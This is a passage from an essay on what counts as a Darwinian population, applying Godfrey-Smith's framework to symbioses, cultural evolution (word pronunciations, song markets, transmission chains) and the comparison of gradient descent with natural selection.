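Stencel (2016), in *The relativity of Darwinian populations and the ecology of endosymbiosis*, concludes that population membership is relative to an individual. He starts with a single individual and includes everything that reproduces and affects that individual's survival and reproduction. A cat's population contains rival cats and the bacteria in its gut, but not the bacteria in another cat's gut. Every cat and every bacterium therefore has its own population, which overlaps with others and changes during that individual's life. Stencel accepts that a lion, a gazelle and a virus can belong to the same population.

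His proposal suits the forest well, since each tree has its own set of competitors. Its inclusion of other species is harder to fit with the rest of the framework. Gut bacteria may help a cat to reproduce, but α has no values for help. The Price equation also needs a trait that every member has, and it is hard to think of a useful one that cats and bacteria share. A researcher could avoid both problems by making membership relative but including only competitors of the same kind.

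### Kinds of reproduction

Godfrey-Smith distinguishes three kinds of reproducer. A *simple* reproducer, such as a bacterium, has its own reproductive machinery and needs only resources from outside. A *collective* reproducer, such as an animal, has parts that can also reproduce. A *scaffolded* reproducer relies on outside machinery. Viruses, for example, rely on cells, and neural-network weight files rely on computers.

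Scaffolded reproducers, which rely on outside machinery to reproduce, can still evolve in the paradigm Darwinian way, as HIV does. Queller took Godfrey-Smith to mean that they are less Darwinian, and objected that cowbirds, which leave other birds to raise their young, are no less Darwinian than falcons. Godfrey-Smith replies that he does not hold the view Queller attributes to him. He thinks scaffolding only makes reproduction more fragile, because reproduction stops if the outside machinery is missing.

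Collectives are more difficult. A buffalo herd that splits in two raises the same question as the wolf pack, and someone who says that only the buffalo have reproduced must explain why a human birth is more than the reproduction of cells. Godfrey-Smith treats this as another matter of degree, and describes collectives in a second space with three axes:

- **B**, bottleneck, is how far each new collective begins from a narrow stage, such as a single cell.
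- **G**, reproductive specialization, is how far only certain parts can give rise to new collectives. The letter refers to the *germ line*, the cells that produce eggs and sperm.
- **I**, integration, is how far the parts depend on one another and work as a whole.

Humans are in the paradigm corner, where all three are high. Dennett observes that they have important features in common with oaks and *Volvox*, a green alga whose cells live together in a hollow sphere, that they do not share with aspens and buffalo herds. The reasons are roughly as follows:

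| Collective | Bottleneck | Reproductive specialization | Integration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | High: begins as one cell | High: only the germ line produces children | High |
| *Volvox* | High: begins as one cell | High: a few cells specialize in reproduction | Medium: the cells swim together |
| Aspen spreading by its roots | Low: a new trunk grows from many cells | Low: many parts can produce trunks or seeds | Medium: the trunks share roots |
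| Buffalo herd | Low: a whole group splits off | Low: no special group does the breeding | Low |

A bottleneck matters because it lets selection act on a mutation's effects throughout the body. If a new individual grows from one mutant cell, all its cells inherit the mutation. If it grows from a thousand cells and only one is a mutant, the mutation starts in a thousandth of the body.

Without a bottleneck, a mixture of genetically different cells can pass from one plant to the next, as in the champagne grape Pinot meunier. Growers have propagated it from cuttings for hundreds of years. It differs from Pinot noir because of a mutation in one of the three layers of cells at its growing tips. Each cutting includes all three layers, so the mixture survives. A vine grown from seed would not inherit the mutation, because pollen and ovules come from a different layer. A mutant cell in a French vine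 is therefore more closely related to mutant cells in a New Zealand vine than to cells of another layer right next to it.

### Body cells and de-Darwinization

The cells of a human body, like those of a worker ant, are clearly a Darwinian population. Godfrey-Smith estimates that human cells acquire about 1.8 point mutations per division. Two cells whose last common ancestor lived 40 divisions ago would therefore differ at about 144 places in their DNA.

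Body cells are still far from the paradigm corner of the main space. The body suppresses competition among its cells, which lowers α. S is low too, because whether a cell line ends up in the germ line depends heavily on its position in the embryo. Lines in the germ line can continue in the next generation, while all the others end when the body dies. If a mutation made skin cells divide twice as fast, the skin would contain more copies of it, but the eggs or sperm would not. This loss of evolutionary potential is the central example of de-Darwinization.

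The loss can be partial, and it can reverse. Cancer cells compete again, although their success normally ends with the death of the body. In an oak, each branch produces its own pollen and ovules, so a mutation at a growing tip can reach the next generation. An oak's cells have therefore lost less of their evolutionary potential than a human's. Mitochondria, the parts of cells where respiration takes place, descend from free-living bacteria and have lost most of their genes to the cell nucleus, but they still multiply on a partly independent schedule.

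### Reproduction without shared matter

When a cell divides, each daughter contains some of the parent's matter. The philosopher James Griesemer held that reproduction requires such material overlap, but Godfrey-Smith disagrees because of retroviruses such as HIV. A retrovirus makes the infected cell copy viral RNA into DNA, which the cell then uses to make the RNA and proteins that form new viruses. None of the parent's matter ends up in its offspring, except by accidental recycling, but the offspring inherit small variations. Godfrey-Smith calls this *formal* reproduction, in which a parent determines the structure of its offspring without supplying matter.

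Prions are a more doubtful case. A prion is a misfolded protein that makes other proteins with the same amino acid sequence misfold in the same way. It gives the new prion its shape but not its matter or sequence. Godfrey-Smith thinks this may be closer to changing an existing thing than to producing a new one. Zhang and Li (2025), in *Defending the Importance of Lineage-Forming Reproduction in Evolution by Natural Selection*, count it as reproduction. They argue that a normal protein is not yet a prion, so a prion that converts one has helped produce a new prion and is its parent.

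Dennett devised a human example in which Herb and Alice have their genomes sequenced. A computer program simulates the formation of their eggs and sperm and combines one of each at random. A laboratory then builds the resulting DNA and puts it into a human egg, which develops into a baby called Hal. Dennett contrasts Hal with an infant who has the same genes by coincidence. He thinks that only Hal is the offspring of Herb and Alice, because a causal process that began with them made Hal's genes resemble theirs.

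Godfrey-Smith agrees that Hal is their offspring, though he adds that the woman who provided the egg is a parent too. He and Dennett disagree about why. Dennett thinks the case shows that reproduction is fundamentally the transmission of information, whereas Godfrey-Smith thinks it shows only that information-processing machines can help to re-create a structure. He points out that spies could enable a rival navy to copy a submarine without sending any coded description, by smuggling out a crucial part from which engineers could work out the rest. The disagreement makes little difference to the classification, because both would identify the same parents and could measure H in the same way.

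### Selection by persistence

The philosopher Frédéric Bouchard argues, more radically, that selection depends on how long things persist and needs no reproduction. An aspen that keeps spreading can live for thousands of years and crowd out other species without producing any new genetic individuals. Bouchard counts this as evolutionary success, and thinks natural selection can also change an aspen from within, as some of its trunks flourish and others die.

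Papale (2020), in *Evolution by means of natural selection without reproduction*, shares Bouchard's aim but disagrees with him about the aspen. On Papale's view, if trunks give rise to new trunks that resemble them, the plant's growth consists of its parts reproducing. Bouchard finds no reproduction there because he counts only the production of new genetic individuals. Papale adds that a population without any reproduction would probably die out before its members could accumulate improvements.

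Godfrey-Smith accepts that persistence can partly substitute for reproduction, because a group that survives has more time to change into something new, but he calls this a weaker link. Dennett objects that Godfrey-Smith gives no grounds for calling it weaker.

Reproduction makes it much more likely that one useful change will build on another. Suppose that a million objects cannot reproduce, and each has a 10% chance of breaking up in any year. They last ten years on average, or ten million years in total. If a useful change happens to each object once in a million years on average, only about ten will ever have it. Suppose that this change doubles their remaining lives to 20 years, and that a second change, equally rare, would build on it. The ten objects have 200 years between them to acquire the second change, so the chance that any of them does is about one in 5,000. If the objects could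 reproduce, and copies of an improved one replaced all the others, a million objects would have the first change and the second would occur about once a year.

Weak selection may still have been important before reproduction began, as Dennett thinks it was among early chemical networks. Bourrat argues that reproduction could have evolved in a population whose members at first only survived. In his account, the population still dies out if its members can produce new individuals but don't pass on that ability. Once offspring inherit it, the population can maintain itself and accumulate adaptations.

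The biologist Ford Doolittle and the philosopher Andrew Inkpen apply persistence to patterns instead of objects, under the slogan "it's the song, not the singer". A chemical cycle can continue while different microbes carry out its steps, just as a song can outlive its singers. *Gaia*, the Earth's living things and their surroundings considered as one system, may be such a pattern. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) describes the usual objection to the idea that Gaia evolves by selection, which is that there is only one Gaia and it has no daughter planets. If persistence is enough for selection, this objection doesn't rule it out. But the microbes that keep a cycle going still reproduce, so the proposal removes only the requirement that the cycle itself have offspring.

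### Memory without parents

In the calculation, a steady supply of new objects from elsewhere would keep the population from dying out, but the newcomers would lack the useful change. To accumulate improvements, a population must replace lost members and retain the effects of earlier selection. The philosopher Mathieu Charbonneau, in *Populations without Reproduction* (2014), calls these requirements *generation* and *memory*. Reproduction normally meets both, but he argues that other processes could too.

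His thought experiment has the following steps:

1. A researcher synthesizes a population of bacteria that cannot reproduce.
2. The researcher adds a poison, which kills some variants more often than others.
3. The researcher records the proportions of the surviving variants in a spreadsheet.
4. The researcher synthesizes a new population with those proportions and repeats the procedure.

The most resistant variant eventually dominates, although no bacterium has an identifiable parent. Zhang and Li object that synthesis breaks the biological link between generations and that the researcher does all the work. In their view, the bacteria do not evolve, just as a person is not swimming if other people underwater control their every movement.

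Neither objection is decisive. The laboratory that made Hal also synthesized his DNA, but he still had parents. Viruses also depend on outside machinery to reproduce, and they evolve very well.

A more important limitation of the experiment is that it produces no new variants. It can explain why resistant bacteria became common but not how a complex form of resistance arose. If the researcher allowed mutations and copied a useful mutant into the next population, all the copies would get their new structure from that one bacterium, their formal parent. Pooling makes parentage impossible to trace among identical bacteria, but a new variant that arises once has an identifiable source.

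Papale accepts that selection can occur without generation. He holds that minimal selection requires memory and differences in fitness, and that paradigmatic selection also requires *regeneration*, any process that maintains or increases the population by producing new members. His main example is the *holobiont*, an animal or plant together with all its microbes. In a model by the biologist Joan Roughgarden, young hosts pick up microbes at random from a common pool. The microbes multiply, and holobionts with more beneficial microbes contribute more offspring to the next generation. All the hosts and microbes then return to separate pools. Beneficial microbes become more common, but each new holobiont draws on so many earlier ones that none stands out as its parent.

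Zhang and Li agree that this is regeneration without lineages, but deny that it is paradigmatic selection. A mutation that kills the host may do little lasting harm to its microbes, which can live elsewhere or colonize other hosts. A complex adaptation of the whole holobiont would also need host and microbial genes that work well together, but the random mixing keeps separating those genes. The model does not test whether selection could overcome this separation, because its holobionts differ only in their number of microbes.

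Papale and Zhang and Li also disagree about who bears the burden of proof. Papale places it on anyone who claims that populations without reproduction can never support selection. Zhang and Li place it on those who want to change the standard account, since nobody has yet found a convincing natural case of complex adaptation without parents and offspring. Their narrower position is easier to defend because it allows weak selection among things that merely persist. It also leaves open whether cultural evolution needs lineages.

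### Ants and acacias

Sterelny used the partnership between ants and acacia trees as evidence that marginal populations are not always weak. Trees and ants reproduce separately, so at most one could call a new partnership the offspring of any earlier partnership from which its tree or its ants descend. It might then have one parent through the tree and an unrelated one through the ants, and a new ant colony could change the partnership's parentage by taking over the tree.

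Sterelny thinks that Godfrey-Smith's framework offers only two descriptions of ant-tree partnerships, both unsatisfactory. One treats the partnerships as members of a marginal population. The other treats ants and trees separately, and so includes the ants' guarding behaviour but leaves out its effect on the tree, which is why guarding benefits the ants. Godfrey-Smith's co-evolutionary explanation uses the second description, but it can include the effect on the tree, because biologists can trace the benefit of guarding through the tree and back to the colony.

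The same reasoning applies to bobtail squid, which depend on bacteria for their light. A young squid usually starts its colony with about six to twelve bacterial cells from the seawater, so squid and bacteria come together in each generation without reproducing as a unit. In *Individuality and Selection Redux*, Prieto rejects the assumption that a unit of selection must be an individual. Godfrey-Smith maintains that things that do not reproduce are not units of selection, however well adapted they are.

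Conflict between the partners supports his description of the acacias. At a site in Kenya, one species of ant removes nearly all of its tree's side buds except those at the swollen thorns, effectively sterilizing the tree. This would be a strange adaptation if the partners reproduced as a unit, but separate populations can evolve traits that harm their partners.

Partnerships can also become Darwinian individuals. Godfrey-Smith imagines ants that protect their tree's seedlings and later send part of their colony to live in those seedlings. If the trees and ants came to depend on each other for reproduction, selection could act on whole partnerships. He would then expect more complex adaptations than the present arrangement has produced. Something similar happened when the bacterial ancestors of mitochondria became permanent parts of larger cells.

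## Cultural evolution

People learn words, songs and techniques from one another, and these change over the generations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution*, Darwin endorsed the linguist Max Müller's idea of a "struggle for life" among words, and meant it literally when he called the survival of favoured words natural selection. To place culture in Godfrey-Smith's space, we must first decide which population is supposed to be evolving.

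### People and cultural items

Godfrey-Smith's 2009 book distinguishes two candidates for Darwinian populations in culture, and Abrantes examines them in detail in *Culture and Transitions in Individuality*. One is a population of people who differ in what they have learned. Suppose some parents know how to remove the poison from a root crop and teach their children to do it. If more of their children survive, the skill spreads by ordinary natural selection, although the children inherit it through teaching rather than genes.

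The other population consists of the cultural items themselves, such as songs or ways of pronouncing a word. An item's offspring are the later items that people model on it. This is formal reproduction, since a song passes on its structure but no physical matter.

The same habit can succeed in one population while causing failure in the other. In *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, Nettle (2020) considers societies where it is hard to both gain prestige and have many children. If others imitate the prestigious, the habits that lead to small families will spread even though they reduce births. He thinks this may explain why small families became common.

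Whether cultural items form a Darwinian population depends partly on how people choose what to imitate. Godfrey-Smith compares three rules:

- **Imitate your best neighbour.** Each person copies the neighbour whose behaviour pays best. Every new behaviour has a single parent, and a successful one can start a branching family tree.
- **Copy the common.** Each person does what most neighbours do. If seven of a fisherman's ten neighbours use nets, he will too, but he would have done so without any particular one of them. His behaviour has no single parent, so Godfrey-Smith denies that such behaviours evolve in a Darwinian way.
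- **Best response.** Each person works out what would have paid best, whether or not any neighbour does it.

Godfrey-Smith imagines biological evolution producing people who copy the most common behaviour, then people who imitate their most successful neighbour, and finally people who work out the best response for themselves. The pool of behaviours would become Darwinian at the second stage and stop being Darwinian at the third, because people had become smarter.

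Parentage can also be unclear when influence is mutual. Two researchers who revise a theory by email influence each other repeatedly, so neither is simply the other's cultural parent. Nettle considers treating successive versions of an item as the individuals instead, since earlier versions influence later ones but not the reverse. This works if each version draws on a few identifiable predecessors, but not for a song influenced slightly by thousands of other songs, as well as by films and world events.

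Abrantes argues that copying the most common behaviour can make culture more Darwinian at the level of groups. If everyone follows the local majority, variation (V) becomes low within each group but stays high among groups. Godfrey-Smith objects that groups mostly grow, persist or die out, and he counts such processes as marginal unless the groups also reproduce. Abrantes suggests treating persistence as a form of reproduction suited to groups. This would change how the processes are classified, but not what selection can produce.

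### Copying and rebuilding

In *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?*, Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber (2014) adapt one of Godfrey-Smith's diagrams to distinguish three nested kinds of model. In an *evolutionary* model, the frequencies of different types at one time largely explain their frequencies later. A *selectional* model adds reproduction, with variation, heritability and differences in fitness. A *replicative* model adds that replication makes items heritable. Memetics, which treats cultural items called memes as counterparts of genes, uses a replicative model.

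Most formal work on culture has been selectional. *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?* recounts that Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman, and later Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, started from the mathematics of population genetics. Claidière and colleagues think that culture as a whole fits only the evolutionary model, because learners often rebuild an item instead of copying it. A student who sees a spelling mistake on the board will usually write the correct spelling in her notes. A child learning the word "dog" can imitate its sound, but she cannot observe its meaning and has to work it out from the situation.

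If learners rebuild items in similar ways, the results converge on particular forms, called *attractors*. This process is called *cultural attraction*. For example, children hear "red" applied to many different shades, but human colour vision makes roughly the same shade stand out as the best example, so the word's meaning stays stable even though nobody copies it exactly.

A tradition can last a long time even if people don't copy it accurately. If all learners rebuild a tune in the same form, each version will match everyone else's as closely as it matches the teacher's. Absolute resemblance is then high, but the comparative resemblance that selection needs is missing.

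Claidière and colleagues give a numerical example in which English speakers borrow the Latin word "data" and pronounce it either "dar-ta" or "day-ta". On average, each use leads to the following numbers of later uses:

| Earlier use | Later "dar-ta" | Later "day-ta" |
|---|---|---|
| "dar-ta" | 5 | 4 |
| "day-ta" | 0.1 | 5 |

The two pronunciations of "data" are equally good at producing their own kind. But people who hear "dar-ta" often say "day-ta", which fits the English sound system better, and the reverse is rare. If "day-ta" starts at 0.1% of uses, it reaches 44% after one step and eventually settles at 86%. If each pronunciation led only to its own kind, "day-ta" would stay at 0.1%.

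If we count every later use as the offspring of the use that led to it, selection works against the winner, "day-ta", which has 5.1 offspring to nine for "dar-ta". In the final mixture, selection raises the share of "dar-ta" by about eight percentage points at each step, and biased learning lowers it by the same amount.

The word "attractor" itself has several meanings. Buskell (2017), in *What are cultural attractors?*, finds four:

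- a pattern in how individuals transform what they learn
- a point around which variants cluster
- a variant that becomes more common
- an equilibrium where the population settles

Selection, like attraction, can make a variant common or bring a population to equilibrium, so only the pattern in how individuals transform items distinguishes the two. Claidière and colleagues accept that selection is a special case of attraction in their broad sense. They also accept that calling something an attractor does not explain its success. The explanation has to come from causes such as human perception or the local environment.

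### Songs that get simpler

Attraction moves change from the selection term of the Price equation to the transmission term. Nettle illustrates this with songs that differ in *entropy*, here meaning how hard the next note is to predict. Songs with low entropy are repetitive and easy to learn, so a steady fall in entropy looks like an improvement in design. A singer's cultural fitness is the number of learners the singer influences.

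He simulated 1,000 singers over 20 generations, with five teachers for each learner, under three sets of assumptions:

1. Learners prefer singers with simple songs, and on average reproduce the entropy of what they hear. Selection lowers entropy.
2. Learners choose their teachers at random, but forget details and replace them with something more predictable. Transmission lowers entropy without selection.
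3. Learners prefer virtuosi with complex songs, but simplify what they learn. Selection raises entropy, and transmission lowers it by more.

Average entropy fell almost identically in all three simulations. A historian who finds that songs have become simpler therefore can't conclude that selection was responsible, because selection may have been absent or may even have favoured complexity.

A simple formula connects attraction with heritability. Suppose that learners move a fraction k of the way from their teachers' value Z to an attractor A:

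Z′ = (1 − k)Z + kA

The slope of Z′ against Z is 1 − k, so stronger attraction means lower heritability. Suppose k is 0.25, A is 2 and the average complexity of songs is 10. If singers of complex songs attract more learners, so that the average weighted by number of learners is 11, selection raises average complexity by 1. Learners then move a quarter of the way from 11 to 2, which lowers the average by 2.25, to 8.75.

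If selection keeps contributing +1 each generation, complexity will fall until it reaches 5, where the two terms cancel. Without selection, it would approach 2. Selection can therefore affect where a tradition ends up even if the tradition has been moving in the direction opposite to selection.

In biology the transmission term is usually close to zero, because the machinery that copies DNA works the same way whatever the DNA does. Nettle would therefore reserve "Darwinian" for processes that have clear lines of descent and in which selection is prominent in producing design. Claidière and colleagues apply the word to population thinking in general. Nettle objects that this broad usage would include theories like Lamarck's, in which organisms change to meet a felt need.

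Selection may still explain cultural design indirectly. In cultures where painters could choose which way a sitter looked, portraits increasingly showed people looking straight at the viewer. Claidière and colleagues link this trend to human sensitivity to direct gaze. If natural selection produced that sensitivity, it helped shape the portraits by acting on people's ancestors, even without selection among the portraits.

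### The grain of description

Some of the disagreement comes from describing the same process at different scales. Godfrey-Smith distinguishes three levels in *SFI Cultural Evolution Workshop*, his summary of a 2014 meeting in Santa Fe. At the micro level, individuals learn and make things. At the meso level, a new bow design or taboo spreads through a population. At the macro level, whole cultures split or die out. People might rebuild items at the micro level while the population still changes roughly as a selectional model predicts.

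In another example from Claidière and colleagues, each person who remembers a folktale tells it to six listeners, and a listener must hear it five times on average to remember it. If we follow each step, memories produce tellings and tellings produce memories, so neither directly produces its own kind. If we count only memories, each leads to 6/5 = 1.2 new ones, and a catchier tale with a rate of 1.5 would spread faster. This coarser description restores differences in reproduction but not single parents, because each memory combines about five tellings, possibly by different people.

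Nettle reports a similar point from a 2012 paper by Godfrey-Smith. The comparison with genes may fail for how individuals learn but still help researchers at larger scales, for instance to reconstruct the family tree of a group of languages.

### Transmission chains

Experiments can separate the two terms. In a transmission-chain experiment, a participant receives material such as a story and reproduces it after a short delay. The next participant does the same with that version, and so on. Every version has exactly one offspring, so the design rules out selection. Researchers also know the parent of each version, which makes the chains a good test of H.

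According to Nettle, the end product often has little connection with the original after a few generations. This can happen even if each step is fairly accurate. If 70% of the difference between two versions survives each retelling, only 17% remains after five.

The changes are also systematic. Invented languages acquire regular grammar, and rhythms acquire features found in music around the world. In the computer model in *Culture without copying or selection* (Acerbi, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2021), learners produce and maintain culture just by transforming what they learn in similar ways.

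Other experiments have allowed selection. In one, by MacCallum and colleagues, the public chose among computer-generated tunes. Nettle compares it with Ravignani and Delgado's transmission chains, which had biased transmission but no selection. Both experiments produced features common in human music. Eriksson and Coultas measured both selection and biased transmission by recording which stories people chose to read and how they retold them. Disgusting content had an advantage at each stage.

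These results show that selection is not necessary for some kinds of cultural design. They probably underestimate H for everyday culture, because a participant in a chain usually learns from a single version. Outside the laboratory, people hear a popular song many times from many singers, so they can correct one singer's mistakes.

### A market for songs

Transmission chains test H by giving every version the same number of offspring. To assess S, we need to know why some items have more offspring than others. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) reports an experiment in which 14,341 people could download songs they did not know. Only some of them could see what earlier participants had chosen.

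Stronger social influence made success more unequal and less predictable. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but any other result was possible. The pattern held in a second pool of participants with quite different demographics and preferences.

A song's melody is intrinsic to it, but its download count is not, so social influence lowered S. The effect can be large even if all the songs are equally good. Suppose 100 people each download one of two songs. If they choose independently and at random, the chance that either song gets at least 80 downloads is about one in a billion.

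If each song instead starts with one download, and each person chooses a song with a probability equal to its share of downloads so far, every possible split of the 100 new downloads is equally likely. The chance that one song gets at least 80 then rises to 42%. More listeners would not make the shares more equal, because later listeners tend to choose the song that happened to get ahead early.

*Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, tested the effect of popularity more directly by making unpopular songs appear popular and vice versa. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, although this did not hold for the market as a whole. The recordings had not changed, so differences in apparent popularity must have caused some of the differences in success.

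The market is better evidence about the distribution of songs than about their origins. Downloading copies a song perfectly, and no new songs appeared in response to earlier hits. The experiments therefore do not show how much social influence affects the kind of music musicians write.

### Has culture become less Darwinian?

In *Perspectives on Cultural Evolution*, his introduction to the Santa Fe meeting, Dennett argues that human culture has been de-Darwinizing. Early humans benefited from tools and customs that they did not understand. Their descendants gradually became more critical and foresighted, and people now try to redesign almost everything deliberately. The writer Susan Blackmore took the opposite view at the meeting, arguing that technology has made copying more accurate and that automated search is beginning to replace human designers.

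Dennett and Blackmore may both be right, because they emphasize different features. Printing presses and computers raise H, while deliberate design makes variation more directed. Godfrey-Smith proposed a separate space for culture whose axes are comprehension, centralization and *saltation* (change in large jumps). He considers culture more Darwinian when all three are low. If people understand their problems well enough, good solutions can recur and accumulate without imitation and selection.

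Defenders of cultural selection reply that it is compatible with deliberate design. Lewens's *Cultural selection* (2024) cites Alex Mesoudi, Andrew Whiten and Kevin Laland, who argue that culture has the key Darwinian properties of variation, competition, inheritance and accumulation. It also quotes Joseph Henrich, Boyd and Richerson, who, like Godfrey-Smith, do not require variation to be random, though this leaves open how much selection explains.

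Lewens has a better answer to that question. Cultural selection helps explain the origin of the steam engine only because no inventor had the insight to design a perfect one from nothing. Inventors usually start from designs that already work moderately well. When such a design spreads, more people can tinker with it, which makes the next improvement more likely. Godfrey-Smith's origin explanation for complex organs works the same way, although inventors' changes are more directed than mutations.

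Richerson disagreed with Dennett, arguing that places like Silicon Valley are "Darwinian pressure cookers". Engineers there look for small improvements to existing designs, and companies combine these into products and compete ruthlessly. Dennett replied that this is closer to what Darwin called methodical selection, the deliberate choices of plant and animal breeders. Engineers' preconceptions narrow the search before the market tests anything. Richerson's example shows that competition remains intense, but not that it produced most of the improvement.

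The history may also be less simple than Dennett suggests, because even a standard example of culture without comprehension may have involved some insight. Henrich describes communities that make poisonous food safe by following steps whose purpose they do not understand, and he argues that people improved these techniques by copying selectively. For example, the Tukanoan people of Amazonia make bread from manioc, a poisonous root crop, and wait two days before they consider it ready to cook. Lewens argues that blind imitation cannot explain how the effective steps arose. He attributes them partly to judicious learning and to a general taste for fermented food, which acts as an attractor.

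### Word forms and engineered technology

Culture is too varied for a single set of scores. The pronunciations of a word within one language community make a useful contrast with the competing designs for a product, such as a kayak or a phone. The table gives rough judgements, not measurements:

| Feature | Word forms | Engineered technology |
|---|---|---|
| H | High: learners imitate sounds closely, though they adapt borrowed words | Medium: factories copy a finished design almost exactly, but engineers deliberately change the next one |
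| V | Low: speakers usually have only a few forms of a word to choose from | High: designers can vary materials, sizes and parts, and borrow from other technologies |
| C | Medium: listeners tolerate small differences, but changing one sound can produce another word | Medium: a slightly longer kayak still floats, but a screw with a slightly different thread may not fit |
| S | Low: success depends on who uses a form, how many others use it and how well it fits the language | Medium: performance matters, but so do marketing and compatibility with what people own |
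| α | High: most speakers settle on one form, so adopting it displaces another | High: most buyers need only one product of a kind, though competition is weaker in a growing market |

The S score for word forms is the most debatable. Müller attributed the success of words to their "inherent virtue", such as being short or easy to say, which would make S high. A short form is short in any language, but how easy it is to say depends partly on the sounds speakers already use. "Day-ta" did well because it matched English, so S may have no definite value here, as with the grebes' courtship displays.

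The scores may make technology look more Darwinian than word forms, which it matches or exceeds on everything except H, but the table does not include the direction of variation. Engineers reject most bad ideas before building anything, so their changes are improvements far more often than random changes would be. A phone's design therefore owes less to selection than its five scores suggest. Learners also change words in biased ways, but usually towards familiar sounds and without trying to improve the word.

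## Gradient descent and evolution strategies

A *neural network* is a mathematical function built from many simple units. Its *parameters* are the numbers that determine how strongly each unit affects the next ones. A large network has billions of parameters, which nobody chooses by hand. A training procedure adjusts them, usually by *gradient descent*.

The procedure needs a *loss*, L, which is a single number that is high when the network performs badly. The *gradient*, ∇L, lists how fast the loss would rise if each parameter increased slightly. Gradient descent moves every parameter a little way in the opposite direction:

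θ′ = θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ is the list, or *vector*, of current parameters, θ′ is the next vector, and η is the *learning rate*, which controls the size of the step. Suppose a network has one parameter and its loss is L = θ²/2. The gradient is θ, so if θ is 1 and η is 0.01, one step takes the parameter to 0.99. Further steps bring it closer to zero, where the loss is lowest. For a real network, the *backpropagation* algorithm calculates the whole gradient at once, usually from a small random batch of training examples.

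Gradient descent resembles an evolving lineage in that each step builds on earlier ones and the result can be very complex. But to decide whether it is Darwinian, we first need to find a population.

### Where the population could be

The most obvious candidate for the population in gradient descent is the current parameter vector, which is a population of one and so has no variation. If we count each vector as the only offspring of the one before it, every parent has exactly average fitness, so the selection term of the Price equation is zero and the transmission term contains the whole step, −η∇L. On this description, gradient descent is an extreme case of directed variation.

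The vectors do vary over time, and each gives rise to the next, which closely resembles it, so this could count as formal reproduction. But each has exactly one successor, as in a transmission chain, so none reproduces more than another. They don't compete either, because each vector disappears when the next replaces it.

*The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) nevertheless treats the past vectors of Adam, a popular refinement of gradient descent, as a population spread over time. Adam combines the latest gradient with earlier ones, so old vectors still influence new ones. This influence fades with age, and at a common setting a gradient from ten steps ago has about a third of the weight of the newest one. A vector with a low loss gets no extra weight, so this is not selection for performance.

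Subnetworks, meaning groups of connected units within one network, are a more promising candidate. In 2018 Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed the *lottery ticket hypothesis*, which is that a large untrained network contains small subnetworks that could learn the task on their own about as well as the whole network, because their random starting values happen to suit it. This suggests that training might select the subnetworks with the most suitable starting values.

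A toy network shows how that could work. Suppose a signal can take two paths, and each path multiplies it twice by the same weight, c. The strength of a path is then p = c². The second path is only half as useful as the first, so the network's output is p₁ + p₂/2. If the correct output is 1, the error is e = 1 − p₁ − p₂/2, and the loss is e²/2. When the steps are very small, gradient descent changes the paths at these rates:

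dp₁/dt = 4e p₁

dp₂/dt = 2e p₂

Each path grows in proportion to its current strength, as a colony of bacteria does, and the more useful path has twice the growth rate of the other. The paths also compete, because the growth of either one reduces the error that drives both. If both start with a strength of 0.001, the more useful path ends at about 0.98 and the other at about 0.03.

This process has variation and competition, but a path gets stronger without producing new paths. We could count a path of strength 0.98 as 980 copies of a path of strength 0.001, but the copies could never differ, so an improvement could not arise in one and spread. It is also unclear which groups of units to count, since 20 units can form about a million overlapping groups. Someone who accepts Bouchard's view that selection needs only persistence might call this natural selection. In Godfrey-Smith's scheme, subnetworks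 are a marginal case at best.

### From selection to a gradient step

The case for calling gradient descent Darwinian therefore rests mostly on its mathematical similarity to selection in a different, imaginary population.

Imagine a large population of parameter vectors with mean μ. Each parameter varies independently around its mean in a normal distribution with a small variance, v. Each vector leaves exact copies of itself in proportion to exp(−sL), so vectors with a lower loss leave more copies, and s is the strength of selection. The change in the mean follows in three steps:

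1. Near the mean, the loss is approximately a straight slope: L(θ) ≈ L(μ) + ∇L·(θ − μ).
2. Relative fitness is therefore approximately w ≈ 1 − s∇L·(θ − μ).
3. Since the copies are exact, the change in the mean is just the selection term, Cov(w, θ). The variance of each parameter is v, so this covariance is −sv∇L.

The result is:

Δμ ≈ −sv∇L

This is a gradient-descent step with a learning rate of sv, so the population moves faster when selection is stronger or has more variation to act on.

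We can check the result with the loss L = θ²/2. Suppose the mean is 1, s is 1 and v is 0.01. Multiplying the normal distribution by exp(−θ²/2) gives another normal distribution with mean 1/(1 + sv), or about 0.9901. One step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01 gives 0.99.

The check also shows that the population keeps up with gradient descent only if mutation maintains its variance. Selection reduces the variance from 0.01 to 0.0099, so the next step will be smaller unless mutation restores the difference. After 100 generations, the mean is still at 0.5 without mutation, but it falls to 0.37, as it does under gradient descent, if mutation keeps the variance at 0.01.

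The match gets worse as steps get larger. If v is 3 and s is still 1, selection moves the mean from 1 to 0.25, which is an improvement. Gradient descent with a learning rate of 3 jumps to −2, where the loss is four times its starting value.

### A single network with mutations

Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, derived a similar result for one network at a time. They add a small random mutation to every parameter and calculate the new loss. They keep the mutant if the loss has not risen. Otherwise, they keep it with a probability that falls as the increase gets larger, and return to the old network if they reject it.

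In the limit of small mutations, the expected step is −(sv/2)∇L, where v is the variance of the mutations and s measures how strictly the rule rejects harmful ones. The step is half as large as in the imaginary population because the rule treats all improvements alike and distinguishes only among harmful mutations. Individual runs wander randomly around the average path.

If the rule rejects every harmful mutation, the average step still follows the gradient downhill, but its length no longer depends on the slope's steepness. Whitelam and colleagues tested this version by training networks to reproduce a sine wave. For a network with 90 parameters, the average of 1,000 runs closely followed the matching form of gradient descent. For a deeper network with 7,489 parameters, the average of 100 runs gave each parameter essentially the same value as gradient descent did.

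The match fails if mutations are too large. A network with two parameters, a and b, shows one reason. Let its loss be:

L = (a² + b²)/2 + 5,000(a − b)²

The second term severely penalizes any difference between a and b. If both start at 1, the penalty and its gradient are zero, so gradient descent lowers them together without incurring the penalty. Random mutations almost always change them by different amounts. When the mutations have a standard deviation of 0.1, only about one in 80 lowers the loss, so a rule that rejects harmful mutations makes very slow progress. If the mutations are 10,000 times smaller, nearly half lower the loss. An organ whose parts must change together creates the same difficulty for natural selection.

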